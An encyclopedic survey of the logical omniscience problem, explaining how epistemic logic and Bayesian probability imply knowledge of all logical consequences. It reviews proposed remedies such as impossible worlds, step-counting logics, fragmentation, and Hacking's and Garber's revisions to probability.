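# The logical omniscience problem and reasoning under logical uncertainty

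## Why standard models make an agent know every logical consequence

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing, or being certain of, every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one believes. No person or computer has it, yet it follows from the two most common formal accounts of a reasoning agent: epistemic logic, which represents what agents know, and Bayesian probability, which represents how confident they are. The logical omniscience problem is how to change or defend these accounts, given that real agents are not logically omniscient. Real agents have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things they already know.

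The definition of π determines the digit in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰. Anyone who knows that definition and a method for calculating the digits has, in one sense, all the information needed to name this one. But the calculation is far too long for any computer, and most people, if pressed, would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one in ten. That answer seems sensible, but it is a mistake under the standard models.

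### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Jaakko Hintikka gave epistemic logic its usual form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). On Hintikka's definition, an agent knows p when p is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which all the laws of logic hold. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago 2006) notes that the 1962 book speaks of "model sets" instead, and that Hintikka later called the talk of worlds a symptom of "intellectual megalomania". The definition only requires dividing the possibilities into those that fit what the agent knows and those that do not. Hintikka wrote in 2007 that "this observation is all we need for most of epistemic logic" (quoted in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, Rendsvig and Symons 2019).

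The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives a simple example. Zoe can hear the yard but cannot see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, which always clucks, and a dog, which never barks, so there are four possible worlds. When the hen is there, two of these worlds fit what Zoe hears, one with both animals and one with only the hen. She knows that there is a hen because it is in both worlds, but she does not know whether there is a dog because it is in only one.

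So far this is what one would want. Now suppose that an agent knows p and also knows "if p then q".

1. By the definition, p is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows.
2. For the same reason, "if p then q" is true in every one of those worlds.
3. Pick any of them. Both sentences are true there, and the laws of logic hold there, so q is true there too.
4. The choice of world made no difference, so q is true in all of them. By the definition again, the agent knows q.

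By axiom K, K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq), an agent who knows that p implies q and knows p also knows q. The agent also knows every logical truth, however long and obscure, because a logical truth is true in every possible world and therefore in every world compatible with the agent's knowledge. Together, these two results make the agent logically omniscient without assuming that it does any thinking. If the agent knows some premises that entail q, the nested conditional from those premises to q is a logical truth, so the agent knows it. Applying axiom K once for each premise then shows that the agent also knows q.

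Zoe can be ignorant about the dog because a world with the dog and a world without it both obey the laws of logic. But a finite calculation from the axioms of arithmetic determines the digit of π, so the digit is the same in every possible world where the axioms are true. In these models, an agent who knows the axioms therefore knows the digit.

Axiom K holds in every model of this type, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Many other principles of epistemic logic are optional. For instance, the principle that whoever knows p also knows that they know it depends on an assumption about how the worlds relate to one another, which a logician can drop. Jago lists seven conditions called logical omniscience. The strongest, closure under entailment, implies the others, but settling for a weaker one does not help much. Some of the weaker conditions look harmless, such as the condition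 that whoever knows "p and q" knows p, but another is that whoever knows a sentence knows everything logically equivalent to it. Since all logical truths are equivalent to one another, an agent who knows a single trivial one would know them all.

Hintikka saw the difficulty from the start, conceding in a 1962 book that a person "may fail to see that p entails q", and responded by reinterpreting the logic. On this reading, when p entails q, saying "I know p, but I do not know whether q" need not be false, but it is indefensible, because the speaker would have to withdraw it if shown an argument the speaker would accept. Jago objects that some sentences are too long for anyone to parse, let alone accept. Jago also objects that if "an argument the speaker would accept" is replaced with "a proof", the definition says only that q follows from p when there is a proof of q from p, which gives no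 reason to think that the logic describes knowledge. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989, first published in 1975), Hintikka called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken" and was ready to admit impossible worlds, in which some law of logic fails.

### Credences, coherence and the Dutch book

Bayesians replace knowledge with credence, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability:

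- P(A) is never less than 0.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true. This is the additivity axiom.

The second line directly requires omniscience about logical truths, and omniscience about consequences follows by a short argument. Suppose A implies B. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, so by additivity P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B). No probability exceeds 1, and P(not-B) = 1 − P(B), so P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B). An agent must be at least as confident of a consequence as of the statement that implies it. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore give credence 1 to every theorem, since each theorem follows from finitely many axioms. One of the ten sentences about the digit of π must get credence 1 and the other nine 0, so giving each one-tenth is incoherent.

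The best-known argument for obeying the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own odds, that together lose money whatever happens. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, starts from a premise about which bets are acceptable: a person with credence 0.7 in rain should pay any amount below $7 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain will then pay $5.90 for a $10 ticket on each, $11.80 in all, and collect exactly $10 whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that an agent is open to a Dutch book if and only if the agent's credences violate the axioms. A newer argument, due to James Joyce, uses accuracy instead of money. It says that for any credences that violate the axioms,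 there are others that are closer to the truth in every possible world.

In a Dutch book about logical facts, a single bet is enough for a sure loss. Suppose the digit is 7. A person with credence one-tenth in each digit will pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is 3, and that ticket pays nothing in any possible world. But only somebody who had already calculated the digit could identify a losing ticket. A bookmaker who didn't know the digit and sold all ten tickets at 99 cents each would take in $9.90 and pay out $10.

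The statistician Leonard Savage, who had done much to establish the theory, raised the complaint in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). To comply with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute it, even if the computation costs more than the bet could win. The theory cannot weigh that cost because a coherent agent is already certain of the digit and gains nothing from calculating it. Ian Hacking responded in the same year by requiring a Dutch book to guarantee a loss in every case the bettor has not yet ruled out, including logically impossible cases.

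### Empirical and logical uncertainty

The models handle empirical uncertainty well, but not every kind of ignorance. Suppose a person knows that a computer program takes a number n and prints the nth decimal digit of π, but doesn't know which number from 1 to 10 somebody has typed in. Each is equally likely. The first ten decimals are 1415926535, and three of them are 5s, so a person who knows those decimals should expect a 5 with credence 3/10. The ten possible inputs correspond to ten kinds of possible world, and probability theory gives the rule for counting them.

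Suppose instead that the person knows both the program and the input, which is 10¹⁰⁰, and is unsure what the machine will print only because nobody has done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty. Only one output is compatible with the program and the input, so the person cannot get a probability by counting possibilities. The probability axioms require their credence that the machine will print a 5 to be either 0 or 1.

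An agent with unlimited powers of reasoning and no further evidence would still have its empirical uncertainty, but no logical uncertainty. Evidence can sometimes remove either kind. If the machine did somehow finish, one could read the answer off the screen, and a student can accept a theorem on a tutor's word.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Defenders of these models often accept all of this and reply that the models describe perfect rationality, which real people fall short of. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, distinguishes ordinary standards of rationality, which allow for human limits, from ideal standards, which do not. Only the ideal standards require omniscience, but by those standards any gap in one's logical knowledge is a failing.

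Richard Foley objected in 1993 that knowing all the empirical facts would also be a fine thing to approximate, yet nobody thinks a person is irrational for not knowing how many birds are in a distant tree. He saw no reason to treat logic differently. Smithies replies that a demon who deceives someone about their surroundings leaves their rationality intact, but a demon who makes contradictions seem true to them, or leaves them unsure whether "p and q" is true when p and q are both true, damages it. This suggests a difference between the two domains, though Smithies allows that the intuition can be resisted, and the cases are all elementary. It is much less obvious that someone's rationality suffers from not knowing digit 10¹⁰⁰ of π.

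Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends the ideal on other grounds. In her view, the ideal norms apply to actual humans even though they cannot meet them, so "ought" does not imply "can" here. Any gentler standard has to decide which limits count as excuses (a small memory, say, but perhaps not a habit of wishful thinking), and Carr argues that only convention or context draws that line. She also warns that getting closer to the ideal may not always be better. In the π example, someone who picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it has credences of 0 and 1, just as the ideal agent does, but assigns 1 to the wrong digit nine times in ten.

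Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues against Smithies that even ideal rationality does not require omniscience. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) argues, in reply to Carr, that results about idealised agents need to be checked in other settings before anyone can call them robust. David Thorstad argues that the fixed architecture of a mind, such as its working memory capacity, gives a principled way to distinguish limits that excuse from limits that do not.

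The more damaging reply is that Smithies and Carr may well be right about what a perfect reasoner would believe, but their ideal doesn't help someone who has not finished thinking. Pettigrew describes a first-year student checking Peirce's law, the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, with a four-row truth table. The student begins unsure, becomes more confident as each row comes out true, and is certain at the end. This looks like good reasoning, but by the ideal standard the student's credence should have been 1 throughout, and the standard doesn't explain why it should be higher after three rows than after one. Carr in fact lists immediate updating, as opposed to reasoning that takes time, among the norms of ideal epistemology. Lopez-Wild makes the same point about advice in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, arguing that if everyone is irrational, the theory draws no interesting distinction between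 a careful planner and someone who lives by horoscopes, and offers neither of them a way to improve.

### No program can meet the ideal

One might still hope that the ideal is only a matter of resources, so that a computer with enough time and memory could reach it. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this is false for arithmetic. They take Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, and ask for a function P that gives credence 1 to each of its theorems and obeys additivity, so that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever the axioms prove that A and B are not both true. Either condition is trivial to meet alone: credence 1 in every sentence satisfies the former, and credence 0 in every sentence the latter. No computable function meets both. (A function is computable if some program that always finishes can work out its values,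 to whatever accuracy one likes.)

The proof shows that if such a function existed, a program could use it to construct something that cannot exist. The program would go through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic, choosing either each sentence or its negation so that all the choices so far have positive probability when taken together. At least one option always works, because the probability of the earlier choices is positive and is the sum of two parts, their probability together with the next sentence and their probability together with its negation. The program can find an option that works by calculating both parts to greater and greater accuracy until one is clearly above zero.

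If the procedure runs forever, it produces a complete set of sentences, meaning one that contains every sentence or its negation. The set includes every theorem of Peano arithmetic, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the program never chooses it. The set is consistent, because a contradiction would follow from finitely many of the chosen sentences, which would then have had joint probability 0. It is also computable. But Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, rules out any computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, so no such function exists.

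The obstacle comes from sentences about all numbers at once, which no general method can decide. Single digits of π don't raise it, since a long enough calculation settles any one of them. How much the result matters to the defence of the ideal depends on whether one accepts that "ought" implies "can". Carr rejects that principle for ideal norms, so she can accept the theorem and keep the ideal. Lopez-Wild holds that what no computable agent could do, even in principle, cannot be a norm for real agents. On that view, agents who lack full coherence about arithmetic are not violating a norm.

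Mercier and colleagues also show that a slightly weaker condition than computability can be met. Some functions of the required kind are limit computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses approach the right value without indicating how close the current guess is. Their construction goes down the list of sentences and accepts each one unless the axioms and earlier choices refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. No program can tell in general whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume there is none and go back if it finds one. Accepted sentences get credence 1 and the rest get 0, and averaging several such functions gives values in between.

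Mercier and colleagues are not much reassured by this. Statisticians also rely on methods that are guaranteed only in the long run, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. Here, a guess that has stood unchanged for a billion steps may still be as wrong as possible. Logical induction, a proposal the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published ten years earlier, in 2016, also uses successive guesses and sets conditions that they must meet along the way.

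## Impossible worlds and other changes to the logic of knowledge

Logical omniscience is much less of a problem if, as Hintikka proposed in 1962, the logic describes only what an argument could lead an agent to accept. Omniscience is then harmless for some purposes, such as when computer scientists care only about what information a machine holds, whether or not the machine has time to extract it.

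On this reading, the logic no longer describes what anyone knows at a given moment. A mathematician who finds a proof seems to learn something, but she would already have "known" the theorem as soon as she knew the axioms. The reading also doesn't fit the logic very well. Jago points out that almost anyone would accept that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once. Since this is not a truth of logic, Hintikka's system does not imply that everyone knows it. And an intuitionist, who rejects some classical rules of proof, would refuse some arguments that are valid in the system.

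### Worlds that only look possible

By 1975 Hintikka had changed approach. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, as Jago recounts, Hintikka presented the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

- An agent knows a sentence if and only if it is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows.
- People sometimes know p, which entails q, without knowing q.
- A sentence is a logical truth if and only if it is true in every possible world.
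- Every world compatible with what an agent knows is logically possible.

Hintikka rejected the last one. People do not follow up every consequence of what they know, so they have to take seriously some options that "only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

Veikko Rantala showed how to build worlds like this with what he called urn models. Checking a sentence that contains "everyone" or "someone" is like drawing people from an urn, once for each of these words. In an ordinary world the contents of the urn stay the same, but in an urn model people may disappear between draws. In an example adapted from Jago, there are only two people. Ann knows herself and Bob, and Bob knows only himself. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" takes three draws, and it is false because the only person Bob knows is himself, and he doesn't know Ann. But if Ann disappears before the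 third draw, only Bob is left to check, and the sentence comes out true. Someone who can only follow sentences of up to two draws cannot tell this world from an ordinary one.

Urn models solve only part of the problem. Sentences without "everyone" or "someone" need no draws, so agents still know every truth of propositional logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if"), however complicated. Jago also doubts that the number of draws measures anyone's ability. A mathematician who has just proved a theorem that takes five draws can evidently handle five, so the model implies that she also knows any unrelated theorem of four draws that follows from what she knows.

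### A small model

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) traces the more general semantics, without an urn, to a 1982 paper by Rantala. Possible worlds work as before. Each impossible world comes with a list of sentences, which can be any sentences at all, and a sentence is true there if it is on the list. An agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world, possible or impossible, that the agent has not ruled out. But a sentence is valid, meaning it is a law of the logic, if it is true in all the possible worlds of every model. Impossible worlds don't affect validity, so the ordinary laws of logic remain valid even if the agent doesn't know them.

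Take an agent who has ruled out neither of these two worlds:

| World | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (possible, and the actual world) | true | true | true |
| v (impossible) | on the list | on the list | not on the list |

The agent knows p and "if p then q", because each is true in both worlds. The agent does not know q, because q is missing from v. All this holds at w, a possible world, so axiom K is no longer valid. The proof of omniscience relied on q being true wherever p and "if p then q" are true, which is not the case at v.

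Similarly, an agent who hasn't calculated digit 10¹⁰⁰ of π can still consider ten worlds, one for each value from 0 to 9, although nine of them are impossible.

### Why it is hard to stop halfway

This solution weakens the logic of knowledge too much. If any list of sentences makes a world, an agent can know "p and q" without knowing p. Halpern and Pucella prove that, in models of this type, the only valid principles about knowledge are those that propositional logic guarantees for any sentences. Real people are not omniscient, but they reason better than that. Ideally, the models would exclude only the worlds whose contradictions are easy to find. David Lewis wrote in a letter to Graham Priest that he did reason about "subtly impossible situations" while rejecting blatant ones, but that he did not understand the distinction.

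An obvious repair is to require each world to contain whatever follows from its contents in one easy step, but this makes the agent omniscient again, because every long proof is a chain of short steps. If a world contains the premises of a thousand-step proof, it must contain the result of the first step, then the result of the second, and so on to the conclusion. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the same point about credences. If an agent is always at least as confident in an obvious consequence of a sentence as in the sentence itself, then the agent is at least as confident in the last sentence of a chain of obvious consequences as in the first.

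In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring proves that a weaker requirement also fails. This requirement only excludes worlds with an easily found contradiction, without insisting that worlds contain every easy consequence. Bjerring treats a world as a set of sentences and calls it blatantly impossible if it contains some sentence and its negation, or would after one application of a rule of inference. He also assumes that worlds are maximal, so that for every sentence, a world contains either the sentence or its negation. Given these assumptions, every impossible world is blatantly impossible.

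For example, the sentences A, B, "if A, then if B then C" and not-C are inconsistent, but it takes two steps to show this. A maximal world that contains them must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", then this and B give C in one step, which contradicts not-C. If it contains the negation, then A and the long conditional give "if B then C" in one step, which contradicts the negation. Because a maximal world contains each intermediate line of the proof or that line's negation, some single step must lead from sentences in the world to one whose negation is also in it.

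The general proof uses a standard lemma. Suppose a set of sentences contains exactly one of A and not-A for every A, and contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. Then the set is consistent. A maximal impossible world must therefore contain one of the following:

- some A together with not-A, which is already a contradiction;
- A, "if A then B" and not-B, which give a contradiction after inferring B;
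- the negation of "if A then B" together with either not-A or B. The negated conditional is true only if A is true and B is false, so a single rule yields A and not-B and produces the contradiction.

Bjerring's definition of a step includes that last rule and a similarly generous one for "and". With more ordinary rules, finding the contradiction might take two or three steps, which would do little to solve the problem.

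The assumption to question is that worlds are maximal. World v in the small model is partial, since it contains neither q nor not-q, so the theorem does not apply to it. But a competent agent who knows p and "if p then q" ought to notice that q is missing. If we exclude every world with a gap like that, the argument about the thousand-step proof applies again, since it does not depend on worlds being maximal. Bjerring leaves open whether some less demanding rule about partial worlds would work.

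### Counting steps of reasoning

Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, accept that an agent who is not omniscient must fail to believe some trivial consequence of its beliefs, but argue that this need not make the agent incompetent. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, may not yet have formed the belief that the streets are wet, but can immediately say "yes" when asked whether they are. The logic should represent this ability to infer as well as what the agent already believes.

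They therefore leave the impossible worlds unrestricted and add an operator, ⟨n⟩. Bq means that the agent believes q, and ⟨n⟩Bq means that the agent believes q after some n steps of reasoning. ⟨n⟩Bq is true if q can be made true in all the agent's worlds by adding, to the list of each impossible world the agent has not ruled out, sentences that follow within n applications of the agent's rules. In the small model, q is true at w but not at v, so Bq is false. One step adds q to v, so ⟨1⟩Bq is true.

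Steps add up, so if an agent can reach p in one step and "if p then q" in two, it can reach q in four, because combining them takes one more. Axiom K is replaced by the principle that if q follows from the agent's beliefs in n steps, the agent can come to believe q in n steps. With a complete set of rules and no limit on n, the agent can reach everything an omniscient agent would believe. For digit 10¹⁰⁰ of π, n would be enormous, as it should be.

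Mark Jago has proposed a different solution, in which it is never determinate which trivial consequence an agent has missed, much as nobody can say exactly where a gradual series of shades stops being red. Bjerring and Skipper reply by describing a simple machine that believes p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and can combine two beliefs only once. Its beliefs have exactly one trivial consequence, p₂, so if it has missed a trivial consequence, it must be p₂.

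The step-counting model avoids the collapse, but ⟨n⟩Bq requires only that some suitable chain of n steps exists, not that the agent would find it. The number of steps is therefore a fair measure of difficulty when the agent follows a known procedure, as in calculating a digit of π, but not when it has to search for a proof, since even a short proof can take years to find.

### Awareness, algorithms and probability

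*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) lists impossible worlds, awareness-based logics and "hyperintensional" logics as ways to model agents with limited resources. In awareness logic, all the worlds are possible, but an agent knows a sentence only if it is true in every world the agent has not ruled out and is on a list of sentences the agent is aware of. In algorithmic knowledge, an agent knows a sentence if the agent's algorithm returns "Yes" for it. The most direct method, the syntactic approach, is to list what the agent knows.

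Halpern and Pucella match these approaches to different kinds of ignorance. Awareness suits someone who has never thought of a particular outcome of a war. Algorithmic knowledge suits an eavesdropper who can read an encrypted message only with the right key. Impossible worlds suit someone who cannot tell whether a large number is prime and can imagine either answer.

If an agent can rule out every possible world, the four approaches can represent the same states of knowledge. For any finite list of sentences, even a contradictory one, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. With impossible worlds, the agent has one impossible world left, in which only the listed sentences are true. With awareness, the agent has no worlds left, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them, and the awareness list alone determines what the agent knows. If at least one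 possible world has to remain, neither kind of agent can know both p and not-p.

Adding probability makes the difference between awareness models and impossible-worlds models much larger, because probabilities are assigned to worlds. Awareness models assign them only to possible worlds, so logically equivalent sentences always have the same probability, and the correct value of a given digit of π gets probability 1 whatever the agent is aware of. With impossible worlds, the agent can give the natural answer by assigning one-tenth to each of ten worlds, one for each possible value of the digit. But this again allows too much, because the probabilities of p and not-p can add up to more or less than 1. Halpern and Pucella find that the only remaining constraint is that each probability lies between 0 and 1.

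Hyperintensional logics distinguish between sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, do this by giving each sentence a topic as well as truth conditions. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, apply the idea to ignorance, using an example adapted from Robert Stalnaker. William III of England could consider whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Adding "and England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war" to the sentence "England can avoid a war with France" gives a logically equivalent sentence that he could not grasp.

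This explains William's ignorance well, but not ignorance of a digit of π. Under Kubyshkina and Petrolo's definition, someone who grasps the topic is ignorant of whether a sentence is true only if the sentence is true in some of the worlds they consider possible and false in others. The digit is the same in all of those worlds, so someone who grasps the topic can't be ignorant of it under this definition.

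### Keeping only possible worlds

Stalnaker argued that the standard framework needs no impossible worlds if we are careful about what people are ignorant of. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), illustrates the idea with someone in a T-shirt who says "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". This person knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Likewise, someone who doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces may only be unsure what "dodecahedron" means.

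According to the metalinguistic strategy, people who are unsure about a digit of π don't know whether a sentence such as "digit 10¹⁰⁰ of π is 7" expresses a truth. Words could have had other meanings, so the sentence expresses a truth in some possible worlds and a falsehood in others. But most of these people know what "digit", "π" and "7" mean, and those meanings settle whether the sentence is true. If their knowledge includes everything it entails, they already know the answer. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, calls this the most pressing problem for the strategy and responds by adding a computational model of knowledge and belief.

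Stalnaker himself added the idea of fragmentation, which Lewis also developed in 1982. A fragmented mind has several separate bodies of belief, each consistent and closed under entailment. Someone who believes p in one fragment and "if p then q" in another need not believe q in either.

Elga and Rayo turn this into a decision theory. In their example, two people are trying to complete a six-letter crossword entry ending in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other would immediately say "yes" if asked whether "dreamt" is a word ending in MT. Elga and Rayo represent a person by a table that pairs each kind of situation with its own coherent set of credences, and the person acts on the set for the present situation. Obvious consequences become available in batches as the person's attention moves, so a long proof takes a long train of thought.

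Each set of credences in the table is still logically omniscient. The spelling of "dreamt" is contingent, so credences about it can vary from row to row. But the digit of π is the same in every possible world, so the correct digit gets credence 1 in every row. Fragmentation can therefore deal with mathematics only when combined with Stalnaker's point about words, and Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that even the combination fails.

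### The chess player

Schwarz tests these theories with the example of a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Afterwards a friend explains that the opponent can move the bishop, which leaves only two replies, and that each reply allows a mate. The player already knew how the bishop moves and could have confirmed every other step, so they had all the information but failed to put it together.

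Ignorance about words does not explain the chess player's mistake. Schwarz thinks impossible worlds do little better, because it is hard to say which impossible situation the player had in mind. Two candidates are a situation in which the bishop could not reach that square and one in which its move was not a threat, but neither is plausible.

A defender could answer that the impossible world need not be so detailed. Halpern and Pucella suggest that people describe worlds to themselves only in outline, so Alice can picture a world where a number is prime without picturing how multiplication works there. The player's world could similarly include the rules of chess and the claim that the move is safe, but nothing about how the bishop is stopped. This answers the objection as Schwarz states it, but it only describes the player as missing the mate, without explaining why.

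Fragmentation comes closer, since it treats the player's facts as present but separate. Schwarz objects that existing fragmentation models do not account for why people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. Bjerring and Skipper's model can represent that difference, because combining eight facts takes more steps than combining three. But it treats all the agent's beliefs as equally available at the start, so it does not explain how a chess player can overlook a short mate on one side of the board while working out a longer one on the other.

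Schwarz concludes that the problem is "one of access, not ignorance". People store information in many formats, and they may fail to retrieve it in the form they need because converting it is too hard or the memory is badly indexed. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also separates fragmentation from limits on how people process what they have stored. A better theory would not assume that all information is instantly accessible, and it would not depend on the details of a particular brain or computer. Schwarz is not sure that such a theory exists, since the facts about access may be too varied for any simple description at that level.

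## Hacking's and Garber's changes to Bayesian probability

Bayesian probability makes agents logically omniscient because its axioms refer to what is logically possible. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Hacking replaced logical possibility with what a particular person has not yet ruled out. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber kept the axioms but applied them to a small set of sentences, some of which state logical facts.

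### Personal possibility

On Hacking's definition, a sentence is possible for a person who does not know it to be false. With this personal possibility in place of logical possibility, the axioms become:

- P(A) is never less than 0.
- P(A) = 1 if the person knows that A is true.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if the person knows that A and B are not both true.

For someone who has not calculated digit 10¹⁰⁰ of π, all ten values are possible. The person knows that exactly one is right, so the ten credences must add up to 1, but none has to be 0 or 1. It is now coherent to assign a credence of one-tenth to each value.

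This only works if people can know some premises without knowing what follows from them. Hacking therefore rejected even the rule that anyone who knows p and "if p then q" also knows q, because such rules "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

Hacking also changed the Dutch book standard, so that a person is incoherent only if someone who knows no more than they do can be sure of winning from them. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can win from anyone who gives each value a credence of 0.1, but only by knowing more. Someone who gives each value a credence of 0.2, however, will pay $1.99 for each $10 ticket. A bookmaker with no idea what the digit is can sell them all ten tickets for $19.90 and pay out only $10, so those credences are still incoherent under the new standard. Logical induction uses a similar idea, with traders of limited computing power as the bookmakers.

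The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that this is too lenient. If a person has not noticed an inconsistency in their own credences, neither will a bookmaker who knows no more than they do, so the person counts as rational however obvious the inconsistency is. Skipper and Bjerring endorse the objection in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. Hacking had foreseen the worry that his theory would excuse people from reasoning at all. He answered that there might be "a better club to hand" than the Dutch book, namely the principle that people should reason when the answer is worth more to them than the effort.

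### When thinking pays

In Hacking's example, a person can win a prize by correctly saying how two products of binary numbers compare.

| Answer | Credence | Prize if right | Value of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first product is larger | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| The second product is larger | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| They are equal | 0.2 | $4 | $0.80 |

Any guess has an expected value of 80 cents. Someone who does the calculation will win the prize for the right answer, so before starting they should value calculating at 0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40, before costs. That is $1.60 more than guessing. If each step of the calculation costs 25 cents, six steps cost $1.50 and leave a gain of 10 cents, but a seventh would make calculating worse than guessing.

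This answers Savage's complaint that the standard theory cannot account for the effort a calculation takes, at least when the person can tell in advance how long the work will take. They can estimate this for multiplication because the time depends on the number of digits. Someone looking for a proof usually has no such estimate, and making one also takes thought.

### Old evidence

Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980) gave a reason to doubt that logical omniscience is harmless in a theory about how scientists learn from observation. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit, and Newton's theory could not account for all of the shift. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein argued in 1915 that general relativity explained the unexplained part. The shift looks like good evidence for general relativity, but the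 Bayesian definition of evidence implies that it is not.

On that definition, e supports h if P(h given e) is greater than P(h). Let e be the fact about Mercury and h be general relativity. By 1915 everyone concerned was certain of e, so P(e) = 1. That leaves no probability for the case where h is true and e is false, so P(h and e) = P(h). Then:

P(h given e) = P(h and e) / P(e) = P(h) / 1 = P(h)

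So e gives h no support. The same reasoning applies to any old evidence, meaning evidence known before a theory was proposed. Glymour's other examples are Newton's use of Kepler's laws and Copernicus's use of observations going back many centuries.

One reply is that e would have raised our confidence in h if we had not already known e. Garber accepts that something like this may explain why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence today, when mentioning it no longer changes any physicist's mind. But it doesn't explain how Einstein's confidence could rise in 1915, when he already knew about Mercury's orbit.

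Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that h entails e. If a scientist designs a theory to fit an observation, and knows from the start that it does, the observation shouldn't make the scientist more confident later, because the initial credence in the theory already reflects the fit. The surprising cases are those in which the scientist finds the fit afterwards. A logically omniscient scientist never does, because they see everything a theory entails as soon as they consider it. On this view, Bayesians need an account of logical learning even to explain ordinary science.

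### Garber's construction

Hacking made coherence depend on what a person knows. Garber objected that this leaves too little of the mathematical structure of probability theory and brings in the notion of knowledge, which philosophers dispute.

The statistician I. J. Good had suggested another approach, in which probabilities change as a person reasons. On discovering that h entails e, the person sets P(e given h) to 1 and adjusts other credences to restore coherence. Garber objects that this does not determine the new P(h). Suppose P(h) is 0.4 and P(h and e) is 0.3. The two must become equal, but the person could lower P(h) to 0.3, raise P(h and e) to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. The method also fails for old evidence, because P(e given h) is already 1 when e is certain, so the discovery changes nothing.

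Garber preferred ordinary conditionalization, in which the new credence in h is the old credence in h given "h entails e". This changes the credence in h only if "h entails e" starts with a credence below 1. The usual axioms seem to forbid that, since a logical fact holds in every possible world.

Garber gets around this by thinking of Bayesian theory as a hand-held calculator rather than a scientific robot with a single language for all of science and mathematics. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the current problem, here h, e and "h entails e". Garber treats each sentence as an unanalysed unit, like a single letter. Each can be true or false, which makes eight cases, and these play the role of possible worlds. Since "h entails e" is false in four of them, it can have any credence from 0 to 1 without violating the axioms.

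So far nothing connects "h entails e" with entailment, so Garber adds one constraint, which he calls K*:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

This constraint gives probability 0 to any case in which A and "A entails B" are true but B is false. Garber proves that it does not require logical omniscience. At least one coherent set of credences satisfies the constraint while giving every sentence of the form "A entails B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

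Garber admits that K* does not capture everything about entailment. K* would also hold if "A entails B" meant only "A and B", and it does not guarantee that A entails C when A entails B and B entails C. One could add more rules, but each would bring the agent closer to omniscience.

For a numerical example, suppose that e is old evidence with credence 1. The four cases where e is false then have probability 0, and Garber gives the other four these values:

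| | h entails e | h does not entail e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

At first the scientist's credence in h is 0.4. After learning that h entails e, the scientist keeps only the first column, which has a total probability of 0.4. The cases in that column where h is true have a probability of 0.3, so the new credence in h is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

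Garber's construction can also handle a digit of π, if the user enters the ten possible answers as unanalysed sentences and specifies that exactly one is true. But the construction then includes none of the mathematics that determines the digit, so if the user completes half of a long calculation, it cannot derive from the mathematics what their credences should now be.

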